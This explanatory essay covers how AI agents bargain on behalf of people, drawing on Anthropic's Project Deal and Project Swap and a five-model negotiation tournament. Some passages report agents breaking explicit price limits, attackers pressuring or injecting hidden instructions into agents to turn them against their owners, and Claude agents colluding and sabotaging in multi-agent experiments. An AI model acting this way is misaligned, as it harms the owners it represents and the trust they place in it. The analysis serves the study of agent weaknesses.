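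Anthropic also reports that Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. This $5.55 difference probably overstates the gap, because the two groups didn't buy the same things. For the same item, the estimated difference is $2.45. Even that may be too high as a measure of bargaining skill, because the agents chose whom to deal with, and Opus may have been better at finding good opportunities.

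A researcher quoted by Stanford HAI says stronger agents can "exploit" weaker ones, but in *Project Deal* the weaker agent, Haiku, caused some of its own losses. When Haiku sold a lab-grown ruby, it asked for $40 and settled for $35. Opus asked for $60 for the same ruby, and competing buyers bid the price up to $65. Most of the $30 difference came from Haiku's lower asking price, which it set before any buyer replied. Opus also sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same person's agent for $38.

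The people who did worse didn't seem to notice. Participants rated the fairness of deals by Opus 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku 4.06, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 means fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus had got them and 11 preferred what Haiku had. This group is too small to settle the matter, because even if people in general preferred Opus's results by two to one, a sample of 28 would fail to show it more than half the time.

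The participants also had an advantage over ordinary customers because they saw the results of all four markets before answering. A customer with a single agent sees only one price, so competition may do little to correct such losses.

### Which models get the better price

Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, ran a much larger test with invented stakes. Five models from 2025 each played buyer and seller against all five, including themselves. Each of the 25 pairings negotiated over the same 600 listings, for 15,000 negotiations in total. In 400 listings, the buyer's price limit was at or above the seller's, so a deal could benefit both. In the other 200 it was below the seller's, so the only sensible outcome was no deal.

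Each agent knew its own limit but not the other's. The seller posted a price, the buyer replied, and they took turns for up to ten rounds. They could chat freely, but binding offers and acceptances went through separate commands, so there was never any doubt about what an agent had agreed to. These were the results where a worthwhile deal existed, with each model's share of the surplus averaged over the deals it made:

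| Model | Share as buyer | Deals closed as buyer | Share as seller | Deals closed as seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 98.0% | 77.0% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 96.7% | 72.6% | 91.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | about 94% | 49.6% | about 92% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 94.0% | 57.7% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 86.4% | 57.6% | 94.9% |

Sellers usually did better than buyers, probably because they named the first price. The choice of model mattered about as much as the role. If the seller would accept no less than $100 and the buyer would pay no more than $200, their shares of the $100 difference would mean that Gemini 2.5 Flash pays about $188 when it buys from o3, while o3 pays about $138 when it buys from DeepSeek-V3.

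As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its minimum price, while the other models opened at about twice theirs. It then made large concessions, averaging 55% of the gap between its current price and its minimum. With a minimum of $100, it would open at $304, and an average concession would bring it down to about $192, close to where the other models opened.

Of the five models, o3 conceded most slowly as a buyer and Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest. If both had a limit of $200 and opened at $100, then at their average rates o3 would be offering $172 after two concessions and Flash $189. Despite conceding fastest, Flash closed the fewest deals as a buyer. It did worst on the items with the lowest limits, where it got 17% of the surplus, compared with 30% on the items with the highest limits.

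Bergemann and colleagues describe o3's method as price discrimination, which means charging buyers different prices according to what they will pay. It kept 88.4% of the surplus when it sold to Flash and 67.7% when it sold to another o3. The seller who manipulated a mean-based buyer needed a long series of interactions to achieve something similar, whereas an agent that haggles well can do it in a single conversation.

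Because all five models faced the same listings and opponents, the results also give a rough measure of regret. If a failed negotiation counts as zero, o3 got 46.3% of the available surplus as a buyer and Flash got 21.0%. An owner who used Flash throughout therefore has a regret of about 25 percentage points per negotiation relative to o3. This is closer to policy regret than to external regret, because the sellers reacted to each buyer's offers. It is also a minimum, since an untested strategy might do better than o3.

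A buyer can also end up with a smaller share of the surplus when both sides switch to a better agent. When DeepSeek-V3 bought from DeepSeek-V3, the buyer got 48.5% of the surplus. A buyer who switched to o3 got 61.8% from the same seller, but if the seller switched to o3 as well, the buyer's share fell to 32.3%. The buyer may still need the upgrade to avoid getting even less.

These models are no longer new. Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026), a December news item, reports that Yale was presenting an analysis of five "leading" models. This is probably the same study, since the university and the number of negotiations match. The ranking is a poor guide to the models people can use now, but the general finding, that models given the same task get very different shares, is more likely to last.

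Comparisons with people suggest that agents bargain competently on average. *PieArena* (2026) tests agents on negotiation cases from business schools. It collected more than 25,000 negotiations by agents and 167 sessions between humans at an elite business school, and reports that the best agents perform at the level of MBA students.

### Deals that are worse than no deal

The 200 listings where no price could satisfy both sides provide a clearer test of exploitation. Buyers almost never paid more than their limit, but sellers sometimes accepted less than theirs. The percentages that Bergemann and colleagues report imply the following counts:

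| Seller | Sales below its own limit to o3 | Sales below its own limit to the other four buyers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 23 of 200 | 0 of 800 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19 of 200 | 0 of 800 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 together | 8 of 400 | 5 of 1,600 |
| o3 | 0 of 200 | 0 of 800 |

GPT-4.1 never sold at a loss to four of the five buyers, but it did so in more than one in nine negotiations with o3. Testing it against only the other four would have missed this weakness. Tournament results are a poor guide to exploitability in poker for the same reason. No one had trained an agent to exploit GPT-4.1. All the agents had instructions to bargain hard for themselves, and o3 followed them more effectively.

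Bergemann and colleagues attribute these losses to o3's aggressive opening offers. That explanation fits o3's behaviour as a seller better than as a buyer. Where deals were possible, Gemini 2.5 Pro made the deepest cuts to the seller's asking price. As a buyer, o3 stood out more for how little it conceded after its opening offer. If the buyer won't move and doesn't leave, the seller has to leave or give in, and two of the models sometimes gave in.

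The sellers accepted losing deals even though they had all the information they needed to refuse them. The instructions stated the seller's limit, prohibited any deal at a loss, and told it to calculate its gain before acting. The seller could also see the offered price. The model therefore failed to act on what it knew. Bergemann and colleagues think the cause is early training that rewards fluent and agreeable answers, which prepares a model poorly for refusing ten times in a row.

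The scoring could also be part of the explanation. The instructions encouraged agents to explore side offers, such as bonuses and bundles, but the score counted only the price. A seller who took $90 and some extra benefit would have counted as making a loss. Such a seller would still have disobeyed the instructions, which were explicit about the limit.

An owner can prevent this kind of loss without a better model. If the limit is a number and the agent accepts offers through a separate command, a few lines of code can block any acceptance beyond the limit. In an example from Stanford HAI, a buyer hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone that usually cost $1,000, and the agent agreed to pay $900. If $500 was a firm limit, this check would have stopped the purchase. Such a check would be harder to build for a market like *Project Deal*, where agents negotiated in ordinary language without a fixed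 procedure.

This kind of check protects only the security value. The seller with a limit of $100 can no longer accept $90, but a stubborn buyer can still push it down to $101. To get a larger share, the seller has to be willing to lose some sales.

The results don't settle whether skill removes this weakness. o3, the best bargainer of the five, was also the only one that never sold at a loss, which suggests that more capable models make fewer mistakes of this kind. But the other sellers' losses came mostly from meeting o3, and o3 never faced a buyer that outmatched it as much as it outmatched GPT-4.1. A stronger buyer, or one trained against o3, might have gotten it to sell at a loss too.

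### Better models or better instructions

If an agent bargains badly, its owner might try telling it to be tougher. Some participants in *Project Deal* did this. One asked for an agent that would start with very low offers, while another didn't want to look like a haggler to colleagues. Aggressive instructions made no statistically significant difference to whether an item sold. Sellers who gave such instructions got about $6 more for their items, but they had also asked for about $26 more in their interviews. After Anthropic adjusted for this, the difference was about $1, which could easily have been chance.

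The estimate for buyers is imprecise. Those with aggressive agents paid an estimated $0.56 more (p = 0.778), which implies a margin of error of nearly $4 in each direction. Aggressive agents could therefore have saved buyers more than $3, which is larger than the estimated saving from using Opus instead of Haiku. *Project Deal* shows that the choice of model mattered, but it doesn't rule out an effect of instructions.

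Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026) made a better comparison. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, and Claude agents traded the books on their behalf. Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and different instructions. The choice of model again affected an agent's negotiating results more than the instructions did.

All five models in the tournament received the same instructions, which included expert advice on making high opening offers, conceding gradually and deciding when to leave. Flash still conceded quickly as a buyer, so good instructions evidently don't make all models bargain equally well.

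Instructions may still help a given model. Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (*Advancing AI Negotiations*, 2025) held a competition in which people wrote and refined instructions for negotiating agents, which then took part in more than 180,000 negotiations. They found that principles from the theory of human negotiation still mattered when both sides were AI agents. Anthropic also acknowledges that its result is in some tension with work by Imas, Lee and Misra, who found that people's prompting strategies affect how well their agents do. A competitor who revises a full strategy gives an agent much more instruction than someone who mentions in an interview that they like to bargain hard.

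### What an agent doesn't know about its owner

An agent can also make bad trades because it has misunderstood what its owner wants. In *Project Swap*, each participant talked to Claude for about five minutes and separately ranked ten books. The agent's ranking agreed with the participant's on 61% of pairs, or about 27 of the 45 pairs. Guessing would have got 22 or 23 right.

Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation. It also concludes that the trading itself went well, and that the market fell short mainly because agents lacked information about the people they represented. In one case from *Project Deal*, an agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

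Nobody exploited these agents, but an agent that is unsure what its owner likes is easier to exploit because it has less information for judging the other side's sales talk. If it wrongly believes its owner would pay $150 for a snowboard, a check on its spending limit won't stop it from paying $140.

What the other side knows also matters. Anthropic warns that as agents deal with companies, somebody may trick them into revealing confidential information, or hide instructions in a message to make them act against their owners. A seller that discovers the buyer's limit is $200 can ask for $199 and refuse to go lower. Better bargainers have more to lose from such a leak. At the tournament's average shares, a buyer represented by o3 would otherwise have paid an o3 seller about $168, so the leak could cost it up to $31. A buyer represented by Flash would have paid about $188, so it could lose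 only $11.

Agents that hide their limits sometimes fail to find a deal that would benefit both. Lack of skill is not the only reason. In 1983, the economists Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that when both limits are private, no voluntary procedure that gives both sides a reason to be honest, and needs no outside subsidy, can guarantee every worthwhile trade. Bergemann and colleagues cite the theorem as background to their finding that even the strongest agents missed some of the possible gains.

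Splitting the difference between two agents' stated limits rewards lying. If the seller would accept as little as $100 and the buyer would pay up to $200, honest disclosure gives a price of $150. But a seller who falsely claims a limit of $150 would get $175, and a buyer who expects this has a reason to lie too. If both exaggerate enough, their stated limits no longer overlap and they lose the sale. An agent that always told the truth would complete every possible trade with others like itself, but lose heavily to those that lied. Disclosure would work much better if each side could verify the other's limit, but an owner's private valuation is about the hardest thing to verify.

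### Training an agent to hold out

Bergemann and colleagues also tried to teach two small open models, Qwen3 with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters, to bargain better. They first trained the models to imitate negotiations that DeepSeek-R1 had conducted with itself. This roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus, but they closed fewer deals. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, in which a Qwen3 model attempted each negotiation with GPT-4.1 eight times and training reinforced the attempts that scored above the average of the eight. After this stage, the models closed more deals but lost part of the surplus they had gained.

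The researchers attribute the problem to the reward, which did not distinguish a sensible refusal from a loss-making acceptance. A seller with a limit of $100 should learn that refusing $90 is better than taking it. If the reward doesn't reflect that difference, further training can't teach it, and an agent that learns to close more deals may also learn to close bad ones. Their proposed remedies include an explicit penalty for breaking the limit.

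They also recommend more varied opponents, and the tournament results support this. They had trained against only GPT-4.1 to keep training stable, and considered it good enough to be a useful challenge. But as a buyer in the tournament's 200 hopeless listings, GPT-4.1 pushed a seller below its limit at most once in 1,000 negotiations, while o3 did so 50 times. A seller trained only against GPT-4.1 would therefore rarely face the kind of pressure that makes sellers give in. Self-play left a similar gap in KataGo's training.

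The first training stage did make the models' share of the surplus more even across cheap and expensive items, and this effect did carry over to opponents they hadn't met in training. Bergemann and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had learned to scale their offers to an item's value rather than just memorising prices. Some bargaining skills apparently generalise, but an even share across prices doesn't show that the models can resist an opponent who is looking for a weakness.

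### Repeated dealings and deliberate attacks

None of the large tests measured what happens when the same two agents meet repeatedly, the situation that most of the theory about learners and optimizers describes. In the tournament, each listing was a separate negotiation. An agent that remembers nothing between negotiations can't learn from its losses, but it also has no learning process across them for an opponent to manipulate. Like a frozen game-playing program, it faces the risk that an opponent that does remember can keep trying until something works.

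A large company could exploit a weakness in a selling agent cheaply. Suppose a buyer discovers that a popular selling agent sells at a loss in 23 of every 200 negotiations where the buyer refuses to raise an offer below the seller's cost. Each failed attempt takes only a few minutes of computing, so the buyer can approach every seller who uses the agent and keep the deals that come through. A seller who meets this buyer once sees one bad sale and cannot tell that it is part of a pattern, but the company that supplies the agent could if it collects the results.

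Opponent shaping has worked against small language models in games with only two moves, and open-ended negotiation gives an attacker many more options. Bergemann and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Xia and others in which adversarial tactics pressured models into irrational concessions. The models in that study are now at least two generations out of date, and the 2025 models' low rate of violations against most opponents suggests some improvement since.

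Long relationships, such as those with a regular supplier, may be difficult for agents even without an attacker. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes experiments in which groups of Claude agents produced coordination failures, collusion and sabotage. According to the paper, agents work together efficiently when one can treat another as a tool, with a clear request and a clear answer, but they have more trouble treating each other as long-lived peers with goals of their own.

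Collusion would also harm people whose agents bargain well. If several sellers' agents learned to keep their prices at $190, a buyer with a limit of $200 could refuse every unfair offer and still find nothing cheaper. Improving the buyer's agent wouldn't fix this. Whoever runs the market would have to intervene, or a new seller would have to charge less.
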